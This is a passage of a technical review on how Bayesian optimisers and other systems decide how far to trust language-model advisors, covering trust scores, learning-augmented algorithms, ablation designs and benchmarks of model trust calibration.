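| Threshold | Best value, porous material (14 variables) | Predictions per experiment | Best value, fullerene reaction (3 variables) | Predictions per experiment |
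|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10.78 | 1.5 | 0.9490 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 11.23 | 2.7 | 0.9512 | 3.9 |
| 0.85 | 11.17 | 5.3 | 0.9499 | 14.6 |

The best values with thresholds of 0.75 and 0.85 differ by less than the variation between runs, so the exact threshold seems to matter little as long as it isn't too low. The predictions matter more, since replacing them with random numbers slowed the search and gave a worse final result.

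LABO re-estimates ρ from real results, but as published ρ is a poor trust score. LABO fits it by least squares without an intercept, so it mostly captures whether predictions and results have the same overall size. If the model predicts 8, 10 and 12 and the true results are 10, 12 and 8, the predictions tend to rank the options the wrong way round, yet ρ is 0.96. A builder who wants ρ to reflect reliability should first subtract each set's average from its values, which gives −0.5 in this example.

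The third method comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) describes a controller that decides whether to ask a language model for advice. The controller predicts the answers the model might give and estimates how much each one would improve the agent's later rewards. It averages these gains, subtracts a margin for error and calls the model only if the remainder is at least the price of a call. A second check then decides whether the agent acts on the answer.

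They tested the controller with two small Qwen models as advisors in BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent follows simple instructions. The table shows totals over 60 episodes with the smaller model, on a task where advice helped.

| Rule | Average reward | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never call | 0.093 | 0 |
| Always call | 0.056 | 3,408 |
| Call when the predicted value exceeds the price | 0.122 | 75 |

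The controller beat both extremes, but the timing of its calls may have contributed little to its success. Shihab and colleagues tested a simple schedule that made the same number of calls, all of them early, and its reward was statistically indistinguishable from the controller's in every comparison. Placing the calls at random did worse than the controller in only one of four comparisons. On a second task, advice brought no benefit, but the controller still made about 60 calls.

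The controller seems to provide a reasonable number of calls without tuning. Shihab and colleagues chose the best fixed number on four tasks and applied it to a fifth, repeating this for each task. On average, the result was 0.0078 below that of the best choice for the held-out task. The controller came within 0.002 of that best choice, although these figures have no error bars. For an optimiser, this suggests that getting the total amount of advice roughly right matters more than the exact timing of each call.

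When the researchers corrupted half of the advice, the second check let through about 47% of the bad answers and rejected about a third of the good ones. Switching it off raised the average reward slightly. The formally proven margin was too large to be useful. At 2.14, it exceeded the value of any possible call, so a controller that used it never asked for advice. The useful margin came from calibration data, and the proof does not cover it.

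### Consistency, robustness and the price of trust

Computer scientists study the same choice under the name of learning-augmented algorithms, which use predictions that may be wrong. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines its two main measures. Consistency is how close an algorithm comes to the best possible result when the prediction is exactly right. Robustness is how close it comes in the worst case, however wrong the prediction is. Many algorithms have a trust parameter, and adjusting it improves one measure but worsens the other.

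The standard example is the rent-or-buy problem. Suppose a laboratory can rent an instrument for 1 a day or buy it for 100, but doesn't know how long its project will last. If it knew, it would buy at once for a project of at least 100 days and rent throughout for a shorter one. Instead, it has a forecast of the project's length and picks a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller value means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is 100 days or more, the laboratory buys on day 100λ. If the forecast is shorter, it waits until day 100/λ to buy.

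| λ | Buy if forecast is long | Buy if forecast is short | Cost limit, forecast right | Cost limit, forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Day 20 | Day 500 | 1.2 times the best | 6 times the best |
| 0.5 | Day 50 | Day 200 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 1 | Day 100 | Day 100 | 2 times | 2 times |

With λ = 0.5 and a correct forecast of a long project, the laboratory rents for 49 days and then buys, paying 149 in total against a best possible 100. If the forecast is wrong and the project ends on day 50, the laboratory has still paid 149, when renting throughout would have cost 50. If the forecast is for a short project but the project lasts a year, the laboratory pays 199 in rent and then 100 to buy, which is again almost three times the best possible cost. No deterministic rule can improve both limits at once, apart from small effects of rounding to whole days.

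These limits describe only perfect and terrible forecasts. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) shows that some rules with the best possible trade-off are brittle, meaning that a tiny error in the prediction can lead to their worst case. For example, a seller who holds out for a forecast top price will reject the highest offer if it falls just short, and may have to accept the lowest price at the end. Choosing the threshold partly at random makes the average result worsen more gradually as the forecast error grows, but the seller gets a somewhat lower price on average when the forecast is right. A hard cut-off on a trust score is brittle in much the same way.

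A track record becomes useful when the same kind of forecast arrives many times. Benomar and Perchet also consider forecasts that correctly distinguish long projects from short ones with a known probability Q. Suppose the laboratory always buys on day 100 after a short forecast and only has to choose the day to buy after a long one. The expected cost, relative to the best possible, is then at most the larger of

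1 + Qλ + (1 − Q) and 1 + (1 − Q)/λ.

The first expression applies to long projects and the second to short ones. If Q is 90%, it is best to buy on about day 28, and the expected cost is at most 1.35 times the lowest possible cost. If Q is 60%, the best day is about 55 and the limit rises to 1.73 times. An estimated success rate can therefore be converted directly into a level of trust, but only if the rate is stable enough to estimate.

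Zhao and colleagues point out that the trust parameter in these results is fixed before anyone knows the size of the error. Adjusting it during use requires an observable sign of the error and a separate proof. An intervention score is such a sign, but the proofs for fixed parameters don't apply to a trust score that uses it.

### When learning the trust parameter improves the guarantee

*Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives such a proof for a control problem. A controller steers a system, such as a robot following a path, while outside disturbances push the system off course. The controller receives predictions of the disturbances from a source it can't fully trust. It multiplies the correction that the predictions call for by λ and adds the result to its usual action. λ = 1 means full trust and λ = 0 means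 none, the reverse of the rent-or-buy example.

They first describe a simple cut-off, in which the controller follows the predictions until their total error passes a threshold, then ignores them permanently. This rule can achieve perfect consistency and almost the best possible robustness. But the proof uses a threshold so small that nearly any error would make the controller stop using the predictions, so predictions that are good but imperfect would bring no benefit.

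Their main method recalculates λ at every step. In the simplest case, where each disturbance affects only the next step, it chooses

λ = sum of (actual × predicted) / sum of (predicted²),

which is the value that would have worked best so far. If the predicted disturbances were 2, 4 and 2 and the actual ones were 1, 3 and 1, λ is 16/24, or 0.67. The full formula also accounts for the effect of each error on later steps.

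Learning λ changes how the guarantee depends on the total prediction error, ε. With every constant in the formulas set to 1, a fixed λ limits the extra cost to λ²ε + (1 − λ)², up to a ceiling that depends on the size of the predictions. Learning λ limits it to ε/(1 + ε), plus a term for how much the disturbances and predictions vary.

| Prediction error ε | Extra cost, λ fixed at 0.8 | Extra cost, λ learned |
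|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 6.44 | 0.91 |

The learned version levels off, while the fixed one keeps rising towards its upper limit. In simulations of robot tracking and electric-vehicle charging, the self-tuning controller did nearly as well as the best fixed λ chosen with hindsight.

This is the strongest theoretical case for adapting trust, but Li and colleagues rely on conditions that a short search lacks. Their controller has an exact model of how the system responds to its actions. After every step it observes the true disturbance, whatever λ it used, so it can calculate how any other λ would have performed. The chemist sees results only for the mixtures she tests, not for the rejected candidate. The variation term must also stay small, which is easier over thousands of similar control steps than over ten interventions in a search where improvements become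 rarer.

### Matching the method to the search

The number of interventions matters most because it determines how accurately a trust score can measure the quality of the advisor's suggestions. With fewer than about five, the score is mostly noise. With twenty, the standard error of a 30% success rate is 10 percentage points, so the score can reveal large differences in quality if quality changes slowly.

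Whether to request a suggestion that may be rejected depends on how much time and money a model call takes. Chang and colleagues' checking methods call the model at every step, and on one two-variable problem they took 167 and 197 seconds per run, compared with 93 for Transient and 12 for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. These times are trivial next to a laboratory experiment but substantial when a test takes a second. Rejecting a bad suggestion saves more when tests are slow or expensive.

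The chemist's search belongs in the third row of the table because she expects about ten interventions, a call costs little, a test costs a great deal, and her advisor will probably become less useful. The cut-offs of five and twenty are rough, and no study has compared all these methods across all these conditions.

| Expected interventions | Cost of a call | Cost of a test | Advisor's quality | Suggested method |
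|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Any | High | Any | Let the model choose the starting points and a few early tests |
| 5 to 20 | High | High | Probably falls | Falling schedule, calling the model only when the draw favours it |
| 5 to 20 | Low | High | Probably falls | Gaussian process check on every suggestion, with a shrinking tolerance |
| 5 to 20 | Low | High | May rise or fall | The same check, with a tolerance set by a trust score and a cap on the model's total tests |
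| More than 20 | Low | Low | Steady | Alternate between model and optimiser |
| More than 20 | High | Low | Steady | Trust score with a long window, used to set how often to call |
| More than 20 | Any | Any | May rise or fall | Trust score with a shorter window and a minimum rate of trials |

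## Testing whether the trust score improves results

Cissé and colleagues tested BORA against other optimisers, and it usually did better. But their experiments measure the whole system, including the starting points that the language model chooses. They report no run with the trust score switched off, so their results don't show how much the score contributes.

### BORA's experiments

The advisor was GPT-4o-mini, and the six tasks had 4 to 15 variables. Two tasks were standard test functions, Levy and Ackley. The other four simulated a solar panel's daily output, a throw in the ball game pétanque, sugar beet growing in a greenhouse, and the chemist's hydrogen problem. Each search had 105 tests, and Cissé and colleagues repeated each search ten times.

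BORA's two strongest rivals were ColaBO and HypBO, versions of Bayesian optimisation that take an expert's beliefs about where the best settings lie and keep them fixed throughout the search. GPT-4o-mini supplied those beliefs, except on the hydrogen problem, where HypBO used a summary of chemists' prior knowledge. Comparing BORA with these methods is fairer than comparing it with ordinary Bayesian optimisation, because they also received advice, though only at the start.

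On the hydrogen problem, BORA's cumulative regret was 47% lower than ColaBO's. Cumulative regret adds up the gap to the optimum over the whole search, so a good start lowers it substantially. Suppose the gap halves every 20 tests in two searches, but one begins 18 tests ahead. Its cumulative regret is 46% lower, even though both searches improve at the same rate.

Cissé and colleagues also ran sign tests, which count how many tasks each method wins and ignore the size of the wins. The p-value was 0.02 against HypBO and 0.20 against ColaBO, which BORA beat on five of the six tasks. If two methods are equally good, the chance that a particular one wins all six tasks is 1/64, or 0.016, and the chance that either one does is 0.031. The reported 0.02 fits 0.016, so BORA presumably beat HypBO on every task. Their correction for making two comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05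 to 0.025, so the result against HypBO is significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that HypBO is better.

Six tasks are too few for a sign test to detect a difference reliably. Even without the correction, a two-sided test needs six wins out of six to reach significance. A method that wins 80% of tasks in the long run would do that only 26% of the time, so the result against ColaBO does not show that the two methods are equally good. With 20 tasks, 15 wins would be enough, and the same method would win at least that many 80% of the time. The graphs also make the averages look more precise than they are. Their shaded bands extend a quarter of a standard error either side of the average, and a 95% interval from ten runs would be about nine times as wide.

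BORA also beat the language model working alone, with best values up to 67% higher on the hydrogen problem and up to 31% higher on Ackley. The model alone still outperformed half of the other methods.

Sixty BORA runs cost about $5, compared with about $41 for LAEA, an evolutionary algorithm that uses a language model to estimate the quality of every candidate. LAEA needs at least 1,350 of these estimates in a search of 105 tests. BORA costs less because it seldom calls the model, and a fixed schedule with equally few calls would cost about the same.

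### What else could explain the gains

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. BORA's only ablation of its calling rule compared starting plateau lengths of 2, 8 and 32 steps on Ackley. The trust score still adjusted the length in all three versions, so the comparison shows that the frequency of advice affects the search, but not that the frequency should depend on the advisor's record. Replacing the 15 in the plateau formula with zero would be an easy way to test this, because it would keep the length constant and leave the rest of BORA unchanged.

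The model's starting points explain at least one of the six results. On the Levy function, they left almost nothing for the rest of the search to improve, so the model's later suggestions failed and trust in it fell. The scoring formula's trouble with values near zero does not explain the fall, because Cissé and colleagues used a version of the function with a maximum of 806.789 instead of the usual zero. Even without a trust score, BORA might have stopped calling the model, since average uncertainty dropped sharply and BORA makes no calls when uncertainty is below its lower threshold.

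On the hydrogen problem, trust rose because the model kept finding improvements after the search had stalled. But a high score barely changes BORA's behaviour, since even a perfect record leaves the plateau length at seven steps. As long as trust stayed near its starting value, a version with a constant length of seven would have called the model at nearly the same times. The trust score therefore probably contributed little to the 47% reduction in regret.

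Some evidence suggests that a good start can help throughout a search. *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026) compared two searches for ways to make a new compound, Rb₃BiI₆. The search that began from conditions chosen with a language model's help did better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation early on, and its lead grew throughout. The paper suggests that the better starting conditions raised the success rate of the whole search.

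In other systems, the starting points explain only part of the gain. When Chen and colleagues gave ordinary Bayesian optimisation the same starting points as LABO, LABO still did better. *Agentic-MatriBO* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a language model configures the Bayesian optimisation, using four datasets of materials and chemical reactions. The system had the best average final result on all four. When progress was measured only after the starting points, it was well ahead on one dataset, about level with the best rival on two, and behind on the fourth. On the dataset where it led, it kept its advantage when every method began from the same points. BORA still needs to be tested both ways, by measuring progress only after the starting points and by giving every method the same ones.

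### Later tests of BORA

*Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* contains a much larger independent test of BORA, again with GPT-4o-mini. Each method had to choose one of eight machine-learning algorithms and tune its settings, on 104 datasets with 300 evaluations each. BORA's average final rank was 6.07 among nine methods. All four methods that used Bayesian optimisation without a language model ranked better, the worst of them averaging 4.93. BORA and the other existing methods that used a language model were competitive for only about the first 50 evaluations.

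The researchers blame BORA's fixed uncertainty thresholds, which is plausible, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the thresholds from that of the trust score. The tasks were also unlike those BORA was designed for, with 45 or 46 settings in total, many of which apply to only one algorithm.

The same researchers compared their adaptive system with a fixed mix on ten of the datasets. The adaptive version chose between the language model and Bayesian optimisation according to how well the statistical model ranked results hidden from it. The fixed version chose each with 50% probability. The adaptive version did better, with an average rank of 1.6 compared with 2.3 for the fixed version, and both beat versions that used only one source.

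However, the adaptive version also used the language model at different times than a fixed mix would, and probably less often. Across all 104 datasets, it gave the language model an average of 107 of the 300 evaluations, mostly early ones, while a fixed mix would give it about 150. The version with only the language model led for the first 70 evaluations, and the version with only Bayesian optimisation overtook it after about 110. A preset schedule that moved from one to the other might therefore have done as well as the adaptive rule, but the experiment did not include one.

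In the 2026 follow-up by BORA's developers, o3, a stronger model than the earlier advisors, did far better alone than as BORA's advisor. On balance, BORA's rules made the results worse, but again no run isolated the effect of the trust score.

Newer models also make standard test functions less useful for such experiments. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) found that leading reasoning models can output the exact optimum of Ackley and of Rastrigin, another common test function. The researchers therefore added versions disguised by remapping the inputs and rescaling the outputs. But a light disguise may not be enough. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), a language model identified a test function from its results even though the researchers had moved the optimum and renamed the variables.

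A model that identifies the function can give a perfect answer on its first call, and the search then doesn't test how the optimiser manages its trust. Cissé and colleagues hid the functions' names and made Ackley's bounds asymmetric, which may have been enough to prevent GPT-4o-mini from identifying the functions.

### Learned against fixed selection

The closest evidence comes from systems that use several language models to improve a computer program. The optimiser chooses which advisor to call rather than whether to call one, but the question is still whether past results guide the choice better than a fixed rule.

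Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, use an upper-confidence rule to choose among the models. If a new program scores r, and b is the higher of its parent's score and the initial program's score, the model that wrote it earns

reward = exp(max(r − b, 0)) − 1.

A failure gets no reward, and the exponential gives more weight to rare, large gains. A single gain of 2 gets a reward of 6.39, while twenty gains of 0.1 get 2.10 in total. The size of this effect depends on the score's units. A gain of 0.2 gets 2.1 times the reward of a gain of 0.1. If every score were ten times larger, the same two gains would be 2 and 1, and the larger would get 3.7 times the reward of the smaller. ShinkaEvolve normalises the rewards afterwards, but dividing them all by the same number doesn't change that ratio.

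The ablation used the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The limited area keeps the sum from exceeding 2.88, so late improvements are tiny and the exponential hardly changes them. The adaptive rule did better than an equal random mix of the same models. Lange and colleagues call this advantage slight in the figure caption and significant in the text, but they report no significance test, so the caption's description is safer. The adaptive rule also beat GPT-5-nano alone, but this is weak evidence that adaptation helps, because the adaptive rule also used other models.

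Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) adopted the same approach in *MadEvolve* to improve algorithms for cosmology. They replaced the exponential with the raw gain in score, which they found steadier on their relatively smooth problems. They also state that adaptive selection worked better than fixed weights, but they show no comparison. They attribute this to cheap models often being good enough early on, while stronger ones help more later. If so, their rule is not ideal, because averaging each model's whole record and shrinking the exploration bonus over time both delay its response to a model that becomes more useful late in the search.

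Differences between models can be large enough to matter. In *MadEvolve*, Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the system to Bitcoin trading with five models. The improvement rate ranged from 3% to 64%, depending on the model and the task.

A short search may still be unable to use such differences. Samplawski and Cobb (2026), in *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation*, used ShinkaEvolve to write programs that convert data from a medical sensor. A theorem prover, software that checks logical proofs, marked each program as correct or incorrect, so the reward was 1 or 0. They ran ten searches of 20 generations each, and 37.4% of all programs passed. The success rates in the last column are calculated from that figure and the two shares.

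| Model | Share of calls | Share of successes | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.7% | 53.5% | 59% |
| GPT-5-mini | 26.3% | 28.2% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 25.3% | 14.1% | 21% |
| GPT-5-nano | 14.7% | 4.2% | 11% |

At these rates, an equal mix of the four models would have produced about 33% correct programs, and GPT-5 alone about 59%. The adaptive rule shifted calls toward models that produced correct programs more often, but it achieved only a small part of the possible gain. These estimates are rough because later calls could build on programs that already worked, which helps models called late in the search.

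### When almost every reward is zero

In the work on medical data, more than a third of attempts succeeded, but successes are often much rarer. *StraTune* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen to a learned rule when successes are rare. StraTune improves a "skill", a set of written instructions that a language model follows when doing a task. In each round, StraTune can revise the instructions directly, refine a separate draft over several rounds, or generate several versions and compare them.

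A language model normally picks one of these strategies after reading the record of earlier attempts and a summary of what the current instructions still get wrong. Liu and colleagues compared this method with several simpler rules. One repeated the sequence of strategies from an earlier StraTune run. Three others were bandit rules that learned only from a numerical reward. The reward was 1 if a revision replaced the current instructions, 0.5 if the system saved it for the final selection, and 0 otherwise. The table gives test scores out of 100.

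| How the system chose a strategy | Documents | Mathematics | Web pages | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the record | 92.12 | 65.88 | 47.49 | 56.43 |
| Fixed rotation | 91.74 | 65.40 | 46.06 | 52.14 |
| Random choice | 91.10 | 63.98 | 46.58 | 52.50 |
| Copied sequence | 92.00 | 51.66 | 46.18 | 53.21 |
| Best average, with occasional random choices | 91.94 | 55.45 | 46.09 | 49.64 |
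| Thompson sampling | 91.41 | 45.02 | 46.07 | 53.57 |
| Upper confidence bound | 90.92 | 38.39 | 46.02 | 53.21 |
| No revision | 47.88 | 29.38 | 46.09 | 40.00 |

The bandit rules did worse than the language model on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that a run accepted at most two revisions, so almost every reward was zero. The upper-confidence rule kept exploring and used the three strategies 6, 6 and 5 times on the mathematics task. The rule that usually picked the strategy with the best average reward settled on the first one to earn a reward, which it chose in 27 of 30 rounds on the web task.

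The table gives little evidence about how bandit rules compare with fixed ones. On mathematics, the upper-confidence rule behaved almost like the fixed rotation and used the same training samples, yet it scored 27 points lower. Most of that gap must come from chance or from the order in which the strategies came up. Nearly all the figures are from single runs, and a second run of the fixed rotation on spreadsheets scored 45.71 instead of 52.14. The language model's results were much more consistent, averaging 65.40 over four runs on mathematics with a standard deviation of 1.16. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that reading what went wrong helps.

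BORA's trust score also has to work with few successes. Suppose one advisor succeeds in 10% of its interventions and another in 5%. After seven interventions, the better advisor has a 48% chance of having no successes and the worse one a 70% chance. In such cases, BORA's score can still average the partial credit it gives for near misses, but how close the failures came is a poor guide to which advisor is more likely to find an improvement.

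### A test that would isolate the trust score

A test of the trust score should compare BORA with versions that differ only in when they call the advisor. The simulated hydrogen problem is suitable because it is easy to repeat and has a known optimum. Each version, or arm, gets 100 tests after the starting points. The advisor proposes two mixtures at each call, so the kind of advice is the same in every arm.

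All arms should also begin from the same five mixtures, which the language model proposes once for each repeat. Similarly, when Yoon and Li test parts of their own system, they give every version within a repeat the same five starting points and the same random shift of the optimum. Giroux and colleagues also store the advice. In their ablations, they compile the language model's description of the promising region once per task and give the same result to every version that tests a different way of using it, so differences in the model's wording can't affect the comparison.

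| Arm | When the optimiser calls the advisor | What the adaptive arm's lead would measure |
|---|---|---|
| No later advice | Never | The value of any later advice |
| Common rate | At equal intervals, the same for every advisor | The value of adjusting the amount and timing of advice |
| Matched rate | At equal intervals, as often as the adaptive arm in the same repeat | The value of timing |
| Copied schedule | At the steps recorded in another repeat of the adaptive arm | The value of responding to the current search |
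| Frozen score | After a plateau of constant length | The value of the trust score itself |
| Adaptive score | After a plateau whose length depends on trust | – |

The frozen arm is the most important one because it keeps BORA's plateau and uncertainty triggers. Those triggers also respond to results, so the adaptive arm could beat a copied schedule even if the trust score did nothing. The frozen arm should run with several constant lengths, such as 7, 11 and 15 steps. Otherwise, the adaptive arm could beat a badly chosen length merely by making calls less often. The tester should pick the best length on problems other than the one used for the comparison.

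The tester has to run the adaptive arm first to match its number of calls, so the matched fixed-rate arm benefits from the trust score's adjustments to how much advice to use. If the adaptive arm beats the common fixed rate but only ties with the matched rate, the score is useful for setting the amount of advice, but its choice of when to use that advice adds nothing.

### Advisors of known quality

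A real language model is poorly suited to the main test because nobody knows how good its next suggestion will be. On a simulated problem, the tester can instead build artificial advisors whose calls each succeed with probability q. In a successful call, one of the two mixtures closes between 10% and 50% of the gap between the best result so far and the optimum. In a failed call, both mixtures are worse than the best so far.

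| Advisor | How it behaves | What a good trust score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Good | q = 0.6 throughout | Keep calls frequent |
| Random | Proposes mixtures at random | Make calls rare |
| Misleading | Keeps proposing variations on a mixture 10% below the best so far | Make calls at least as rare as for the random advisor |
| Worsening | q drops from 0.6 to 0 partway through | Reduce calls soon after the drop |
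| Improving | q rises from 0 to 0.6 partway through | Increase calls soon after the rise |

The advisor should get worse at a different point in each repeat, for example anywhere between the 20th and 80th test. If the point were always the same, a schedule copied from another repeat would already lower reliance at the right time, and the trust score could not improve on it.

The misleading advisor is a harder test than the random suggestions in the LLINBO experiments, and BORA's formula may even rank the two in the wrong order. A suggestion 10% below the best result so far scores 0.48, while one 70% below scores 0.33. If the misleading advisor's suggestions fall just below the best result and the random ones fall far below it, BORA would rely more on the misleading advisor, although only the random one has much chance of finding a better region.

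A second round should use real language models, since tests with artificial advisors can't show how often the quality of real advice changes during a search. The hydrogen results have been public since the original robot study, so a recent model may suggest good mixtures because they were in its training data. Unpublished measurements would make a better test.

### How many repeats to run

The tester should choose the main measure in advance. The best value found after 100 tests is suitable if the chemist only wants a good mixture, and cumulative regret is suitable if every test matters. The tester should calculate regret only over the tests after the starting points.

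Because the arms share their starting points, the tester can compare them within each repeat and average the differences. For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a standard deviation, the tester needs about 34 repeats. For a quarter of a standard deviation, the tester needs about 128. With ten repeats, the number in BORA's experiments, the tester can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or larger.

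The difference may well be smaller than that, because BORA's formula limits the trust score's effect. On the hydrogen problem, even if the advisor is useless, the score can only reduce the number of calls from about 11 to about 5, saving at most 12 of the 100 tests.

With 34 repeats, six arms and five artificial advisors, the main test needs 1,020 simulated searches, plus a few hundred for the extra frozen lengths. The artificial advisors cost nothing to call. Adding GPT-4o-mini as a real advisor would take 204 more searches, or about $17 at the price Cissé and colleagues paid per run. Showing that the result holds more widely would still require testing on other problems, and the sign-test calculation suggests about 20.

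### What to record and what to look for

For each test, the optimiser should record:

- whether the advisor or the optimiser chose the mixture, and which trigger allowed or blocked a call
- the best so far, and the Gaussian process's prediction and uncertainty for the mixture before the test
- the mixtures the optimiser would have tested if it had not called the advisor
- the intervention score, the trust score and the plateau length
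- the raw result and, for every new record, a repeat measurement
- the model version, the full prompt, the answer and the number of tokens.

The optimiser's rejected mixtures are especially useful in a simulation, because the tester can look up their true values without using any of the budget. The tester can then compare each intervention directly with the mixture the optimiser would have tested at that point.

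Several patterns in these records would point to a specific fault.

| Pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Good and random advisors often have similar trust scores | The window is too short, or failures earn too much credit |
| Trust in the random advisor falls in step with the optimiser's own success rate | The score partly measures how hard the search has become |
| The misleading advisor has a higher trust score than the random one | The score rewards near misses |
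| Trust differs between advisors, but the number of calls hardly does | The rule that turns trust into reliance is too weak |
| Calls remain rare long after the improving advisor has become good | The optimiser tries the advisor too seldom when trust is low |
| Trust rises after records that disappear on repetition | The score rewards measurement noise |
| Adding 100 to every result changes the trust score | The score depends on where zero lies |

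The last check uses the existing log and needs no new searches. The tester can add 100 to every result, recalculate the scores, and see at which steps the optimiser would have called the advisor differently. The tester can also work out how other windows or starting scores would have rated the same interventions, but not how the search would have ended under those settings, because different calls to the advisor would have led to different tests.

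## When another language model decides how much to rely

BORA's optimiser sets the plateau length with a formula, so once an intervention has its score, nothing the advisor writes can change that length. In other systems, such as StraTune, a language model decides how much to rely on the advisor. A chemist could have a second model read the advisor's suggestions and choose which mixtures to test.

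The deciding model can use information that an average of three scores leaves out. It can check the advisor's reasons against known chemistry and detect that only the suggestions containing one particular dye failed. But a well-written argument can also lead it to accept a bad mixture. No formula ties its reliance to the advisor's record, so it may estimate that the advisor is right 30% of the time and still test every suggestion.

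### How much a stated record changes a model's answer

The simplest way to inform a deciding model is to put the advisor's record in its prompt. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested this on two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. The models answered four-choice questions with and without a hint from a predictor whose accuracy the prompt stated. If the predictor is right with probability r, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by

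3r / (1 − r).

At 25% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, the factor is 1 and the hint should change nothing. The factor is 57 at 95% accuracy and about 0.16 at 5%, so raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds by 361. On average, it multiplied the odds by about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Both models still moved towards the hint when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 25%, or even zero.

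The models also moved slightly towards hints from a source that the prompt described as a malicious actor trying to mislead them. They responded much more sensibly when a professor said directly that a particular option was not the answer, and the odds of that option fell by a factor of about 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. A small model may therefore respond better to an instruction to avoid a suggestion than to a low reliability figure attached to it.

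A stated track record does have some effect on a model's answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) varied how a fellow model was described to three others, and its stated track record influenced their answers more than a credential such as "professor" did. The direction is encouraging, but Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the effect can be far too small.

### Good estimates and good decisions

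The best action depends on how reliable an advisor is and on the costs of mistakes, checks and alternatives. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built a benchmark of 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner. The model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the partner's work or pay for a substitute. The prompt states the probabilities and costs, so a program can calculate the best choice at every step.

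In one scenario, the model has to complete a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a large job of type X. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and succeeds 30% of the time. Failures on the three jobs cost 4, 8 and 12. The model can pay 1.80, 2.60 or 3.50 for a backup that always succeeds, but it then learns nothing about the partner. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change redraws the partner's ability at X, with good and weak equally likely.

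The partner's initial chance of success is 72%, so delegating the first job has an expected loss of 0.28 × 4 = 1.12, which is less than the backup's. The result also helps with the third job.

| First job | Partner's chance of success on the third job | Expected cost of delegating it | Cost of backup | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner succeeded | 73.5% | 3.18 | 3.50 | Delegate |
| Backup used, nothing learned | 67.2% | 3.94 | 3.50 | Backup |
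| Partner failed | 51.0% | 5.88 | 3.50 | Backup |

Delegating the first job lowers the expected cost of the third from 3.50 to 3.27. The Y job is worth delegating either way, at an expected cost of 2.24. The total is 1.12 + 2.24 + 3.27 = 6.63, compared with 7.54 if the model starts with the backup. A small change in the estimate, from 67.2% to 73.5%, is enough to change the best action. A failure on the Y job should change nothing, because the partner's abilities at X and Y are independent.

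Chu and Huang ran seven models through every scenario once. The worst model got all three decisions right in 56.5% of scenarios, and the best did so in 96.9%.

| Model | All three decisions right | Unnecessary checks, out of 32 | Best first choice when learning pays, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
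| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

An answer that the scoring program cannot read counts as wrong and ends the scenario, so some of the errors have nothing to do with trust. Qwen never reached 98 later decisions for this reason. Each scenario lost at most two decisions this way, so unreadable answers ended at least 49 of the 141 scenarios Qwen failed.

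Other errors came from models that interpreted the evidence correctly. Chu and Huang gave each model 36 pairs of histories that differed in what had happened or in how the partner behaved. The best choice differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and stayed the same in five. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed their choice in exactly those 31 pairs, but they made the best choice in both histories in only 35, 31 and 34 of the 36 pairs, respectively. In one pair, the model has to pick a contract for the partner's next jobs. The ordinary contract is best after a success, and a more expensive one that rewards performance is best after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet were right to choose more protection after the failure, but they chose too much in both cases, picking the performance contract after a success and an even more protective guaranteed contract after a failure.

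Models also ran tests that were not worth their cost. In 74 scenarios, the model could test one of two contributors before the work began, and in 32 of these the best choice was not to test. The seven models together ran 108 unnecessary tests. Of these, 61 would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have improved a later decision. The other 47 had some value, but less than they cost. In one scenario, a test that cost 0.30 reduced later costs by only 0.046, and every model except Sol ran it. Similarly, it is worthwhile for a chemist to repeat one of the advisor's results only if the new reading could change a later choice.

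Some of the same models missed information that ordinary work would have given them. In one scenario, the model can book a delivery route from one advisor or book routes from two. Booking both has a slightly lower immediate cost (1.837 against 1.860), but the result shows only whether at least one route worked. Booking one advisor's route shows whether that advisor was right, and reduces the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. In the 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Sonnet chose the immediate saving 14 times and Haiku 15 times. Sonnet did pay for an explicit audit in all seven matched scenarios where an audit was the best choice. If an optimiser lets such a model decide when to try a doubtful advisor, the model may rarely do so, so a fixed minimum rate of trials is safer.

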